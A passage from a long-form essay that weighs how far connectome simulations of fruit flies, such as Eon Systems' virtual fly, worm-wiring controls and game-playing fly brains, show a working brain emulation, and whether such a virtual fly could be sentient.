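Brunton's team wrote that a randomly connected network would work equally well, but they never ran one. One reviewer asked them to try a random network, a shuffled worm connectome, or some simpler system in the worm's place. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the worm's wiring helped. Even so, lifelike walking doesn't show that a brain model is right, because a wrong brain produced it too.

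Two reviewers questioned the word "meaningless". Worms move by bending their bodies in waves, so their circuits can produce a rhythm, which the decoder may have used to time the fly's steps. The paper instead attributes the rhythmic activity of the worm's neurons to rhythmic signals from the stepping legs. The team could settle this by cutting off the leg signals and checking whether the rhythm continues. If it does, "meaningless" is too strong, although the fly body would still be walking with a worm's brain.

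A more serious limit is that the result may hold only for rhythmic movement. One reviewer suspected that the worm's connectome would be much harder to adapt to visual navigation, or to a task that needs an internal compass. This seems right, because walking in a straight line is so repetitive that a decoder with good information about the legs has nearly everything it needs, whereas a fly that has to remember a direction needs a network that can store it. Lifelike behaviour on a memory task would therefore be better evidence for a brain model than lifelike walking. Another reviewer complained that imitating a short stretch of behaviour may be a simple task, and that the team had not measured how hard it was.

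The same reviewer pointed out that the criticisms of Eon also apply to many published academic models that use reinforcement learning. They apply only to the extent that those models make claims about the brain. Vaxenburg's team, for instance, did not need its controller to resemble a fly's neurons.

Brunton's team knew their model was useless because they had built it to be. If they had instead used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly, the walking would have looked just as good, and *The digital sphinx* does not offer a way to tell from the results whether such a model means anything. One reviewer suggested that a meaningful model might rely on only a few neurons, whereas the sphinx used many. That would be a weak test, because engineers can train a network to use few neurons without making it more like an animal's.

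### How far the sphinx applies to Eon's fly

The Transmitter asked two other neuroscientists what the sphinx meant for simulations like Eon's. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said even 300 neurons contain "enough randomness" for deep learning to map their activity to a fly's legs. He thought researchers should ask whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. Srinivas Turaga, whose group helped build the visual model that Eon uses, thought any random network might make Eon's virtual body walk.

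Cowley's explanation depends on a trained decoder, and Eon probably didn't have one. Eon says it set the links by hand, and it activates sensory neurons with a known role in living flies. If the links were set by hand, they weren't trained to produce lifelike behaviour from an inaccurate brain model. In this respect, Eon's fly has a better biological basis than the sphinx.

For walking, however, the brain matters even less in Eon's fly than in the sphinx. Every leg command in the sphinx depends on signals that have passed through the worm's neurons. Eon's body controllers can already produce walking, so a random network would be enough as long as something sent them a start signal. Turaga is probably right about walking, but because of the body software rather than the training.

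He is probably wrong about feeding and grooming. In Eon's fly, these behaviours begin only when particular output neurons fire. The links from those neurons to the behaviours are set by hand, so no decoder can compensate if the neurons stay silent. Sugar almost never activated the feeding neuron MN9 in the shuffled and rewired networks that Shiu's and Minnick's teams tested, so a virtual fly with a shuffled brain would probably walk across the sugar without eating. The feeding in the video therefore depends on the wiring, but it adds little evidence beyond the 2024 experiments.

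Steering would be more revealing than walking. A shuffled brain would not be expected to turn the fly toward food, so the fly might walk just as convincingly but miss the banana. Eon could check this by running several shuffled connectomes in the same sandpit, with the same links between brain and body. It has published no such comparison.

### When the real wiring helps

Jin, Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing ran the kind of comparison that the sphinx lacked in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). Their system, the Fly-connectomic Graph Model, uses the FlyWire connectome to control Vaxenburg's virtual fly, and they trained it to walk, turn and fly.

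Each neuron in the model holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage. At every update it adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it and computes a new state of its own:

m = Σ W × h

new state = f(m, η)

Here h is the state of an upstream neuron, and W is the number of excitatory synapses from that neuron minus the number of inhibitory ones. η is a set of trained numbers that describe the receiving neuron, and f is a small trained network that all the neurons share. Training left W fixed but changed f, every neuron's η, the encoder that feeds sensory input into the brain, and the decoder that moves the joints.

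The team first trained the model to imitate the controller that Vaxenburg's team had already built, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They put several other networks through the same two stages and measured how far each fly's orientation strayed from its target, in degrees:

| Network | Straight walk at 2 cm/s | Sharpest turn in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 8.29 |
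| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, but each neuron keeps its number of connections | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Ordinary artificial network, no connectome | 6.76 | 13.90 |
| Completely random wiring | 12.11 | 125.36 |

The real wiring did best at every speed and turning rate the team compared, and it learned faster in the imitation stage. But the top row slightly overstates its advantage. The rewired and random networks had connections of equal strength, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. In that comparison, the real wiring's lead over the rewired network at the sharpest turn falls from 5.3 degrees to 2.6.

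That is still a clear advantage, and it suggests that the pattern of connections between neurons in a fly's brain is a useful starting structure for learning to control a fly's body. Machine-learning researchers call this an inductive bias, meaning a built-in feature that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because the rewired network had as many neurons and connections but did worse than the ordinary network on the straight walk.

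The figures also partly support Turaga and Cowley. With training, even the completely random network kept its heading to within about 12 degrees on the straight walk, and it went badly wrong only on sharp turns. A casual viewer might not notice the difference between a 5-degree error and an 8-degree one, so a short clip of straight walking would be a poor way to tell the real wiring from the rewired version.

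None of this means that the Fly-connectomic Graph Model works like a fly's brain. The encoder compresses 1,253 readings from the body and eyes into 32 numbers and sends the same 32 to every sensory neuron, so a smell neuron receives the same input as a touch neuron. The model treats glutamate as excitatory, an assumption that made Shiu's model less accurate. The decoder, not a nerve cord, turns the brain model's output into joint movements. The virtual fly walks well anyway, so its walking doesn't show whether those choices were correct.

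Jin and colleagues also found that sensory, central and motor neurons in the trained model developed different patterns of activity, which didn't happen in the random network. The team describes the patterns as consistent with recordings from real flies, but did not compare the model with recordings neuron by neuron. It is also unclear which feature of the wiring helps. Rewiring keeps each neuron's number of connections but destroys much else, including the brain's left-right symmetry and its clusters of closely connected neurons. An artificial network with those two features might do just as well without copying a fly's brain.

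### Doom, Mario and Beat Saber

In September 2026 thousands of times more people saw simulated flies play video games than will ever read about angle errors.

That is a guess, but Mineault notes that even Google's AI account on X, which has 2.4 million followers, posted about the craze. The craze began after the 3 September release of MaleCNS, the connectome that includes the nerve cord.

Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science student at Georgia Tech, showed a simulated fly in the game Minecraft. According to 虎嗅网's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, events in the game became inputs to the connectome, and the resulting activity influenced whether the fly flew, groomed or looked for food. Smith added his own rules around the connectome, as Eon had. Other people's flies parked cars, sliced kebabs and traded on simulated markets. The article concludes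 that real neural wiring can produce observable behaviour in a computer, but almost any network will do that if somebody connects its output to a game.

Alex Wormuth's fly played the shooting game Doom. Each frame stimulated sensory neurons, and Wormuth mapped the resulting activity to the game's controls. When the character took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine cells. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes this as "rewarding survival and punishing mistakes", although Wormuth's own post, which Gizmodo reproduces, mentions only a signal for damage. Dopamine helps living flies learn by changing their synapses. Wormuth's project borrowed its neuron settings from Shiu's model, in which synapses never change, so the fly could not learn from the signal unless he also added a rule for changing synapses.

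The fly's eyes were a bigger problem. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's account of another MaleCNS simulation, explains that the first cells in a fly's visual system signal with smoothly varying voltages, not spikes. In a model where every neuron has to spike, the signal dies out before it reaches the central brain. The neurons that should have carried it onward fired 0.9 times a second whatever the camera showed. Wormuth had tried to help by adding a constant current to the early visual cells, but noted that the output neurons chosen on biological grounds still did not fire. So the movement on the screen probably depended little on the pathway a fly uses to steer its legs by sight.

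The hobbyist got around the blockage by measuring motion in the camera image with ordinary software and feeding the result into the fly's motion-detecting neurons, further along the pathway. The wiring beyond that point worked surprisingly well. Image motion made the left DNa02 steering neuron fire 26 times a second and the right one twice a second, and an approaching object strongly activated the giant fibre, the neuron for escape. This is better evidence for the connectome than the Doom video, because the hobbyist measured neurons whose roles in living flies are known.

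But the same simulation has a fault that nobody could see from its behaviour. Any stimulus above about 7 mV sets off a loop of roughly 410 neurons involved in smell and memory, each firing about 400 times a second without ever stopping. The model's 2.2 ms pause after each spike limits a neuron to about 455 spikes a second, so these cells are close to their maximum. The brain controls a small walking machine by setting the speed on each side, and the machine can keep taking normal steps while this happens.

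In Jessica Paquette's video of her fly playing Super Mario 64, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. A few days after the release, TechSpot wrote that it remained to be seen whether her fly or Wormuth's would learn enough to navigate a game. Another developer's fly failed to learn Pong, a much simpler game. In *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn*, Downes (2026) quotes the developer's explanation that a wiring diagram "isn't automatically a working circuit for a task it wasn't built for", and wonders whether fly brains can learn Pong at all. Video games are therefore poor tests of a fly's brain model. Nobody knows how well a living fly would play Pong, so neither success nor failure shows whether the model is accurate.

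The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber looked much more skilful. Its developer said it was overtrained on one music track and could not play others. Such a system can score well by memorising when to move, and Mineault says the fly barely used its visual input.

He examined where the learning took place in the projects whose code he could find. Some developers trained a flexible controller that turns the connectome's activity into actions, which is roughly how the sphinx works. Others used backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, to adjust the simulation itself. If this changes the connection strengths, the network keeps the fly's wiring diagram but not its estimated synapse strengths. He argues that the connectome is "beside the point" in both cases. That is fair if the question is whether a fly's brain is playing the game, but too strong as a claim about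 training in general, since Jin and colleagues found that the real wiring helped even with trained parts all around it.

### Controls that would make behaviour count

Behaviour can be good evidence for a brain model if a wrong model would probably have failed the same test. Several controls would help to establish that, and each deals with a different alternative explanation:

| Control | Explanation it would rule out |
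|---|---|
| Disconnect the brain model and send the body fixed commands | The body software produces the behaviour without the brain |
| Replace the connectome with rewired versions, tuned or trained with equal care | Any network of that size would do |
| Change the scene, or cut off the senses | The system is replaying a memorised sequence |
| Fix the links between brain and body, then test new behaviours | Somebody adjusted the links until the result looked right |
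| Silence particular neurons in the model and in living flies | The model behaves correctly for the wrong reasons |
| Compare the model's activity with recordings that played no part in training | The trained parts are compensating for a wrong brain |

Eon could run the first three with the software it already has. The rewired versions need some care, because a complete shuffle is easy to beat. If the real connectome outperforms only a complete shuffle, its advantage might come simply from having more connections in the right region. Researchers should also try networks that preserve the number of connections between each pair of cell types and randomise only which individual neurons connect.

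The last two controls address the reviewer's question about how anybody could recognise a meaningless model from its results. For example, after training their visual model, Lappalainen and colleagues compared the activity of its neurons with recordings from living flies. The two matched, even though the network had not been trained to reproduce the recordings. The sphinx would fail this kind of test because its neurons don't correspond to any in a fly.

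Brunton and Tuthill's own laboratory has used a connectome simulation in this more careful way. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, simulated the fly's nerve cord and activated its descending neurons in turn. DNg100, which biologists already knew could make a fly walk, produced the strongest rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons. The team then removed neurons from the simulation until they had isolated a rhythm-generating circuit of three, one inhibitory and two excitatory. Other scientists can look for those three neurons in living flies and see what happens to walking without them, whereas the walking sphinx gives them no comparable prediction to test.

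A team at Janelia is also trying to build the link between nervous system and body from anatomy. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model the team presented at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November. They connected each of a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to neurons as well. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, its descending neurons showed activity similar to that of living flies making comparable movements. Artificially activating those neurons made the walking fly turn. The report doesn't quantify the match. The team had not yet released the model, so outsiders could not check whether a rewired nervous system would produce the same activity.

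## Whether a wiring diagram is enough

Andregg argued that if a signed connectome and one simple neuron model are enough to produce a fly's behaviour, most of what matters must lie in the wiring. That would be "great for the feasibility of full emulation", because researchers can already scan a fly's wiring, while the catalogue of neuron behaviour that Hayworth wants could take decades.

The video is weak support for this, but the argument can start from the brain model's earlier success with feeding and grooming.

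The bigger problem is generalizing from feeding to other behaviors. Feeding depends on a short route from taste neurons to a motor neuron, and Shiu's team tested it in a brain that was otherwise silent. Wiring might be nearly all that matters on such a route but not be enough elsewhere. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) notes that two networks with identical wiring can behave differently if their cells have different properties. In that study's model of a fly larva's brain, the overall response depended mainly on how many connections the neurons had and how strong they were, while the exact wiring determined where inputs went.

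Eon Systems is more cautious than its chief executive. Its technical post says that a broad range of behaviour will probably require additional learning, more detailed links to the body and more data on how neurons function.

### The compass and the motion detectors

The fly's compass, with its ring of neurons, is a good example of a circuit whose function follows from its wiring. Liu found that a simulated compass needed the real pattern of connections to maintain the activity that marks a direction, however he chose the other settings. Mineault contrasts flies with the mammalian cortex, where learning plays a larger part.

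The wiring does not make the compass accurate, though. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, built the circuit from the connectomes of four flies and trained each version to remember a direction. Most learned to do so with an error of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. Making every connection 1% stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. When settings trained on one fly's map were used on another's, typical errors were close to the 90 degrees expected from guessing.

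A living fly's compass drifts only gradually in the dark. So the connectome seems to supply the ring, while something else in the fly balances excitation and inhibition.

Motion vision is another success for connectomes, but a qualified one. According to *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), training had to add to the wiring in Lappalainen's visual model 604 numbers that scale the strength of connections between cell types, 65 for how quickly cells respond and 65 for their resting voltages.

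The wiring and the training task together still don't determine those numbers. Lappalainen's team trained 50 versions of the model. Liu points out that two groups of them perform the task almost equally well, but their cells of one type, T4c, respond most strongly to opposite directions of motion. In at least one group, the T4c cells must therefore differ from the real fly's.

Dhawan also tested the 50 versions on an illusion. Real flies turn when they see certain stationary patterns of light and dark, and Dhawan predicted that at least 35 versions would detect motion in the direction that real flies turn. Only three did for each orientation of the pattern, and none did for both.

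Two newer models rely more on the wiring. Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, showed tilted edges to a spiking simulation of the fly's visual system. Neurons that responded most strongly to similar angles formed orderly maps, which biologists associate with the mammalian cortex. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes a network that learns visual tasks by weakening or reversing the fly's existing connections, without adding new ones. Despite the title, training set the strength of each connection, so the result shows that a fly's wiring can support these tasks, but not that it specifies how the fly performs them.

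### A walking rhythm that nobody fitted

The walking circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found in the nerve cord is closer to what Andregg needs. Their simulation of 4,604 neurons required 18,416 numbers that the connectome doesn't provide, such as each neuron's threshold and how quickly it responds. The team drew these at random from plausible ranges rather than fitting them, and repeated the simulation 1,024 times. Activating the walking neuron DNg100 reliably produced a rhythm in the leg motor neurons. The rhythm also persisted despite random errors of up to 10% in the connection strengths, roughly the uncertainty in the synapse counts.

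The simulation also predicted that DNb08, a type of neuron nobody had studied, would produce rhythmic leg movements. When the team used light to activate these neurons in headless flies, the legs moved rhythmically, as if searching for the ground.

The simulated left and right legs were also not coordinated, and some muscles that a walking fly probably uses stayed inactive or had no rhythm. The speed of the rhythm matched the 7 to 15 steps a second of a real fly, but it depended on how quickly the team assumed neurons respond, so the wiring alone did not determine it.

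Some of what is missing may already be in the connectome. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) describes an independent study that traced a five-neuron walking circuit. It shares only one neuron with the three-neuron circuit from the simulation. The five-neuron circuit connects to neurons that inhibit its counterpart on the other side of the body, which could explain how left and right legs alternate. A simulation can therefore fail even when the connectome includes the relevant connections.

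### What the brain-and-cord maps add

A connectome that includes both brain and nerve cord lets researchers follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons that control the muscles in a single animal. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) published such a map of a female fly, called BANC, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. Alexander Bates, the paper's first author, was among the scientists who criticised Eon in March. MaleCNS is a comparable map of a male fly.

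BANC suggests that much of a fly's movement is controlled locally. The main influence on a leg's motor neurons comes from sensors in the same leg, and longer connections link these local loops to one another and to the brain. Brain regions for learning and navigation supervise the whole system. This gives some support to Eon's comparison with driving a car.

The new maps also have gaps. According to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*, BANC does not span the whole body, so the team used earlier research to match its neurons to limbs and sense organs. The researchers have not yet added neuropeptides. Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential "game changer" for simulations, but says that making a complete loop from sensation to movement work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

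Minnick and colleagues tried to build such a loop from BANC without training any of it. They first tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew. Seven worked, but stopped working when the team rewired the network. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. The sugar-sensing neurons supply 7.6% of MN9's input through intermediate neurons, which helps explain why simple models do well on feeding.

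The team then put the simulated nervous system into the NeuroMechFly body. Across nine arenas, the simulated fly found 95% of 32 smell sources, compared with 18% for a rewired version. Much of the steering came from a hand-written rule that compared the smell on the left and right and turned the fly accordingly, so the result is weaker evidence that the wiring can navigate than it first appears. The connectome's main contribution to the turn was a single number for how attractive the smell was. When the team removed the mushroom body, the learning centre that produces this number, and typed in a fixed value instead, the fly again found every source in a test arena.

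That number still depended on the wiring, since it was 1.41 with the real connections and 0.11 with the rewired ones. The experiment shows that an untrained connectome can compute whether a smell is attractive, but not that it can compute how to reach it.

### Four decades with the worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious challenge to Andregg's argument. Biologists published a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, after about 15 years of work. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts roughly ten further maps of the worm's brain or its main nerve centre, from different animals. Nobody has yet used these maps to build a faithful emulation.

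OpenWorm is still working on simulating the whole worm. BAAIWorm, a more recent project from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, combined detailed neuron models with a virtual body and reproduced the worm's zigzag path toward food. That is an achievement, but it is only a small part of what worms do.

For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated single neurons in 113 immobilised worms and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, and estimated from gene activity whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

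Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones, but the model's R² score was below zero, meaning that it did worse than guessing the average response every time. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

Neuropeptides were one reason the worm's wiring did not fully predict responses. They reached cells that had no connection to the neuron releasing them, sometimes in less than a second. In mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better.

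The result doesn't rule out a successful model based on wiring, because the simulation also relied on simple assumptions about how neurons respond. A later study, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, had more success with a small core of neurons involved in moving forward and backward. But the study used data to build its model, so it doesn't support the claim that wiring is enough.

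Researchers disagree about what the worm's history means. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that this history shows a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, blames a lack of neural recordings. The best recordings capture about half the neurons of a worm held still, and less than a third when it can crawl, because its head swings too fast for software to follow.

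Schons's explanation is a good defence of brain emulation, but it does little to defend Andregg. If wiring, signs and a simple neuron model were enough, researchers would need recordings only to check a finished emulation. Schons says they need recordings to build the emulation, because they can't work out the neurons' parameters from the wiring.

Flies could still be easier to emulate than worms. Most worm neurons don't fire spikes, and an error in one neuron may matter more in a nervous system of 302 cells. But some fly neurons are also hard to replace. For example, a fly has only one DNa02 steering neuron on each side.

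### What the map leaves out

A synapse count is only a rough guide to a connection's strength. Minnick's team found that relying on these counts severely impairs the model's sense of smell. In living flies, 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, which encode smells, respond to an odour. In the model, 68% responded, and two odours activated mostly the same cells, so a fly with this brain could hardly tell them apart. Much of the problem came from one class of neuron. When the team reduced its output to 15% of what the synapse counts implied, the response to a typical odour fell to about 7% of Kenyon cells.

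Mislabeling whether a neuron excites or inhibits others can add to such errors. The model treats a neuron called APL as excitatory because software misidentified its neurotransmitter. In a living fly, APL is inhibitory and limits how many neurons respond to a smell.

The map also omits gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly from one neuron to the next. When Minnick's team stimulated neurons that detect approaching objects, the escape neuron fired, but the motor neuron for jumping stayed silent. In living flies, gap junctions join these two neurons. A virtual fly with this wiring would see a threat and stay where it was. The signal reached the motor neuron once the team added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

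Ion channels, the proteins that let electric charge in and out of a neuron, help determine how easily it fires and whether it is active at rest. A model with no resting activity can get even the direction of a turn wrong. A real DNa02 neuron shortens the steps on its own side, so the fly turns that way. Minnick's network had no resting activity to reduce, so DNa02 instead increased the drive to the legs on its own side, and the virtual fly turned the other way. Adding input from the smell receptors corrected the turn for the right DNa02 but not the left.

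How easily neurons fire also affects learning. Liu's model of the mushroom body learned well only when one type of Kenyon cell made up a small share of the active cells. Recordings suggest that the share is about 44% in real flies. At that level the model could not learn, although its wiring was correct.

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and neuropeptides change how neurons respond, and hormones carry signals through the body. Without them, a virtual fly can't become hungry. Neuromodulators can also reverse the apparent effect of a connection. Randi and colleagues describe a worm neuron that has the machinery to inhibit a neuron it connects to but instead excites it, because it also releases a neuropeptide.

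Plasticity is the easiest omission to notice, because a fly without it will keep approaching a smell no matter how often the smell is paired with punishment. Minnick's team added a rule that weakened certain connections in the mushroom body when the fly was punished. All 20 virtual flies reached the smell before training and turned away from it afterward.

At first, punishment had the same effect without the smell, because the overactive Kenyon cells were firing anyway, so the fly hadn't learned to link the two. It did so only after the team corrected the strength of that one class of connection. The result also depended heavily on the speed of learning. At one speed all 20 flies still went to the smell, and at three times that speed none did. A connectome shows where learning could happen, but it doesn't contain the learning rule or its speed.

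Plasticity may also help solve the compass problem. Randi and colleagues cite the fly's compass as a circuit whose connections change with experience, and these changes could keep the compass balanced.

### Random errors and systematic ones

If brains tolerate imperfect copies, as the optimist on LessWrong argued, none of this may need to be exactly right. The sceptic replied that systematic errors, such as the effect of a dose of LSD, don't cancel out as random ones do. Recent simulations support both sides. The walking rhythm survived random errors of 10%, and Minnick's virtual fly still found most of its targets after losing a random 20% of its neurons. It found none after losing the 1% of neurons with the most synapses, though mainly because its legs had almost stopped moving.

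A small systematic error can do a lot of damage in the compass networks. To remember a direction, a network must keep its activity from growing or fading. As a rough illustration, a signal that grows by 1% at every step is almost 50% too large after 40 steps. But Shiu's feeding model still worked after a 30% change once the team had adjusted the stimulation. A feeding signal only has to cross a threshold, so a rough model may be good enough for reflexes but not for memory.

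Training may have made the compass networks more delicate than a real fly's. When Yad and Nabila trained them with a lot of noise, a 5% change in all the weights caused an error of 22 degrees instead of 67. But those networks were less accurate even before the change, with an error of 21 degrees instead of 0.6.

Connectomes also contain systematic errors. BANC records about 37 outgoing connections for the average Kenyon cell, while an earlier map of another fly's brain recorded about 200. Yad and Nabila found that using different synapse-detection software on the same fly changed the measured compass wiring about 80% as much as switching to the most similar other fly.

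A systematic error can be easy to correct once somebody finds it. Most of the damage to the model's sense of smell could be repaired with one number. But Minnick's team knew that the model was wrong, and by how much, only because other researchers had recorded from Kenyon cells in living flies.

### Measurements that could settle the question

Deng's plan for the worm would test how much the wiring leaves out. He wants to add to the connectome the chemical signature of each connection and images of activity throughout the animal while it behaves. Researchers could then build one model from the wiring alone and another from the wiring plus the chemical labels, and compare how well they predict activity that neither was fitted to. If both models did well and the labels made little difference, Andregg's view would look much stronger. If only the second did well, emulation would still be possible,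 but it would also require a chemical map of every brain.

Part of the technology exists. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a version of expansion microscopy for worms. It swells the tissue so that microscopes can see finer detail, and it lets researchers label particular molecules. Recording every neuron in a crawling worm is harder, but it may not be necessary. Dhawan cites theoretical work showing that recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can determine what connectivity leaves uncertain.

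For the fly, Minnick and colleagues propose tests that would show where their model can be trusted. They predict, for example, that DNa01 and DNa02 can steer only if the leg circuits are already active. They also predict that a pathway will drive its target if it supplies a few percent of the target's input, but not if it supplies a few hundredths of a percent.

Both predictions concern circuits that biologists already understand fairly well. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, finds the first connectome-based models promising but notes that they rely on existing knowledge of what a circuit does. Nobody has that knowledge for most of the brain, so a model of those regions would have to reproduce the right activity without anyone knowing what that activity should be.

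## Whether the virtual fly could be conscious

Andregg also raised the possibility that the fly is conscious, which nobody could settle just by recording more neurons. In his thread of 8 March, he wrote that nobody knows what the uploaded fly's experience is, but that Eon takes the possibility seriously and is working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". About a week later he was more definite, telling The Verge that Eon and its academic collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" and that "it can smell, see, taste, etc."

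The virtual fly's ability to smell or taste is a poor reason to think it is conscious. A smoke alarm detects smoke, presumably without experiencing it, and the human eye registers some light too dim for the person to see consciously. Sight is an especially weak reason, because what the virtual fly sees has almost no effect on what it does.

Mineault took the opposite view of the MaleCNS simulations in September, writing without qualification that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" after a Reddit user suggested that people were torturing a virtual fly. He pointed to what connectomes leave out and how little most of the demonstrations use them. These are good reasons to doubt that a virtual fly has a fly's experiences, but they can't prove that it has none.

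Mineault's position is still the more reasonable one. Jonathan Birch, the philosopher who objected to the phrase "uploaded animal", made a relevant point on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. He imagined somebody insisting that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain, but only on Tuesdays. Nobody needs a theory of consciousness to dismiss this claim, because there is no evidence for it.

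People also discussed the virtual fly on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money. Braathen asked whether a fly that exists only in a computer deserves moral consideration, and whether people could improve the world by running millions of them in ideal conditions. Another poster leaned towards concern for the fly but wondered whether its brain was constantly active, like a living fly's. After reading Eon's technical post, the poster became "much less confident", because the system did not seem to be a full copy of a fly's brain.

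The poster's original reasoning depends on three premises:

1. Real fruit flies may be sentient.
2. A faithful emulation of a fly would share whatever makes the fly sentient.
3. Eon's fly is a faithful emulation.

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Consciousness is broader, since a creature might experience a colour without liking or disliking it. Sentience matters more for ethics because a sentient creature can suffer.

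### Whether real flies feel anything

Biologists used to doubt that insects feel pain, partly because badly injured insects often carry on as if nothing had happened. Birch cites reports of a half-dissected fly that flew in to feed and of male mantises that went on mating while their partners ate them. But the entomologist Vincent Wigglesworth, one of the sceptics' main sources, was sure that insects could feel pain from high temperatures.

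Newer experiments look for signs of mood, attention and memory. In a judgement bias test, an animal learns that one colour, such as green, brings a reward and another, such as blue, brings a punishment. When it is then shown a colour in between, a stressed animal is less likely to treat it as a sign of reward, much as an anxious person expects the worst. Researchers have found such biases in bees and fruit flies as well as in mammals and birds.

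Fruit flies can also learn to connect a sight with an event that comes after a gap. In a 2022 experiment that Birch describes, a distraction during the gap disrupted this learning, which suggests that the flies were using attention and working memory. Similar learning in humans seems to involve consciousness. The flies have not yet shown that they can time their response to coincide with the event, which is an important part of the human version.

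*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) adds some stranger examples. Male fruit flies that cannot mate seek out alcohol. Flies that see dead flies live shorter lives, and some flies seem to enjoy riding a carousel. The review also gives a good reason for caution. Animals that receive repeated, inescapable shocks often stop trying to escape, which looks like despair, but experimenters have produced the same state in headless cockroaches.

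Studies of fly behaviour cannot rule out explanations that don't involve consciousness. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* (2026) found that flies share some of the behaviour and brain chemistry that underlie basic human emotions, but it states that its results do not show whether flies have conscious feelings.

Another argument is based on anatomy. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein compare the insect central complex, which contains the fly's compass, with the vertebrate midbrain. They argue that both regions model the moving body in its surroundings and use that model to determine what the animal needs most. If this is enough for simple experiences in vertebrates, as some scientists think, it may also be enough in insects.

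Birch concludes that fruit flies are "sentience candidates". He means that the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore, and that scientists know enough to design precautions. This is a much weaker claim than saying that flies are probably sentient. As the blog post *The edge of sentience in animals* explains, Birch also takes seriously the views that sentience requires a mammal's neocortex or even a primate's brain, and if either is right, flies are not sentient.

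### Whether a copy would feel what a fly feels

The premise about emulations depends on a question that philosophers have long disputed. Computational functionalists think a machine performing the same computations as a brain would have the same experiences. Eon seems to agree, since Gizmodo reports that the company thinks a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious.

Functionalists disagree about how closely the computations have to match. The most permissive think the same general kind of computation is enough. Others might require a copy of what happens inside each neuron. Birch gives the example of a single neuron in the worm *C. elegans*: one part tracks the position of the head, another tracks the strength of a smell, and the neuron combines the two to steer the worm. A model that represents each neuron by a single voltage would miss this.

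Opponents of functionalism say that running the right program is not enough to produce consciousness. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. A functionalist can reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so the question is whether experience is like calculation in this respect.

Some opponents tie experience to life. On their view, an animal feels hunger because it has a body to keep alive, and a program that represents hunger has nothing at stake. Others tie experience to physical structure. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and a computer chip that simulates a fly is still organised like a chip. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who examines the prospects for emulation in *Everything and More*, objects that particular neural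 hardware may be essential to consciousness, as Chomanski reports.

The argument about the central complex already relies partly on functionalism. A fly's central complex and a human midbrain have different circuits, so the comparison supports fly sentience only if different circuits can produce experience by doing a similar job. Someone who accepts this could still hold that the circuits must be alive, but would need a separate reason.

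Birch leaves the dispute open, but argues that if an emulated insect behaves in the ways that made the living insect a sentience candidate, people should treat the emulation as a candidate too. He admits that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, but thinks people shouldn't risk assuming that it does. He also told 80,000 Hours that sentience is more likely in an animal than in its emulation.

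Anders Sandberg, who now advises Eon, proposed a similar rule in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), twelve years before the video. He recommends judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. The bioethics site BioEdge quotes him as saying that people should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system".

Someone can follow these rules and take precautions without believing that a virtual fly is sentient. Suppose, for illustration, that they think there is a 30% chance that flies are sentient, and a 40% chance that a faithful emulation would be sentient if flies are. The emulation would then have a 12% chance of being sentient, which might still be high enough to justify precautions.

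### Why the argument fails for Eon's fly

Eon's fly is not a faithful emulation. Eon Systems says in its technical post that the fly largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal state, and much of the evidence for sentience in flies depends on them.

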